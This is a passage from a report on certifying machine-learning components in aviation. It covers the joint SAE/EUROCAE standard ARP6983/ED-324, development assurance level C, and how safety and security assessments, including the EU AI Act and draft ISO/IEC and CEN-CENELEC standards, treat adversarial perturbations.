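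An attack success rate alone would not answer these questions. To connect it to the safety assessment, an applicant would have to show which disturbances in the operational domain the perturbation budget represents and how the resulting errors affect the flight. Closed-loop tests with limits in physical units, such as degrees of roll or metres of visibility, suit this better than pixel noise on stored images.

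### The industry standard

Regulators in both regions expect to rely partly on industry standards. Two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, are jointly writing one, numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, for aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. Their committee's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes the seventh draft.

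The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, which would include runway and aircraft detectors. It excludes policies trained by reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. It also excludes components that need a development assurance level higher than C.

Level C normally applies where a failure would noticeably reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, but would not be catastrophic. For large aircraft, guidance usually limits such failures to one per 100,000 flight hours. By the calculation above, 300,000 independent simulated hours without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, provided the simulator and its traffic and weather were realistic. Simulating that many hours is demanding but possible, whereas simulating three billion is not. A camera that backs up other landing aids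 might therefore fit within level C, but a network that could cause a crash on its own would not.

The committee planned to hold a second SAE ballot in March 2026, after the first produced about 1,800 comments, and to publish the standard in June. It is unclear whether it met the June date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a supporting document for the standard and a report on reinforcement learning as drafts due in June 2027. Even a published standard would not be law, though regulators could accept it as a way of showing compliance.

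### Safety duties and security duties

The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 does not cover information security. Adversarial perturbations can still fall within its scope, because the same test can support both a safety argument and a security argument. Each argument requires different information about the perturbation.

In a safety assessment, the disturbances are ordinary ones such as haze, a dirty lens or a skid mark. The applicant can estimate how often each one occurs and combine this with the harm it would do. Past frequencies are a poor guide in a security assessment, because an attacker deliberately looks for the worst case and can repeat a perturbation that would almost never occur naturally. The attack success rate matters more for security, but only when considered with the access the attack requires. A white-box pixel attack that works on 90% of images requires getting inside the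 aircraft's computer, where there may be easier ways to cause harm, while a runway pattern that works 20% of the time requires only paint and access to the runway.

The AI Act makes a similar division. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it lists adversarial examples separately under cybersecurity, among the attacks that developers must address where appropriate. A researcher would call both properties robustness, so an applicant who reports "robustness results" to a regulator should state which of the two requirements the results are meant to meet.

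Aviation bodies also treat safety and information security separately. EASA's concept paper has separate sections on safety assessment and information security. The SAE and EUROCAE committee created a separate group for information security in July 2025, and its report on the subject is due at the end of 2026.

Two general AI standards, neither specific to aviation, may eventually fill in some of the detail. A European draft on cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers adversarial examples and is meant to provide objective criteria for whether a countermeasure is adequate. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. A draft on the robustness of neural networks from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC, numbered 24029-3, defines stability as the ability to produce the same output under specified perturbations of the input. A manufacturer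 using this definition must therefore state the perturbations when claiming that a network is stable. The Beijing draft's attack success rate lacks that information.
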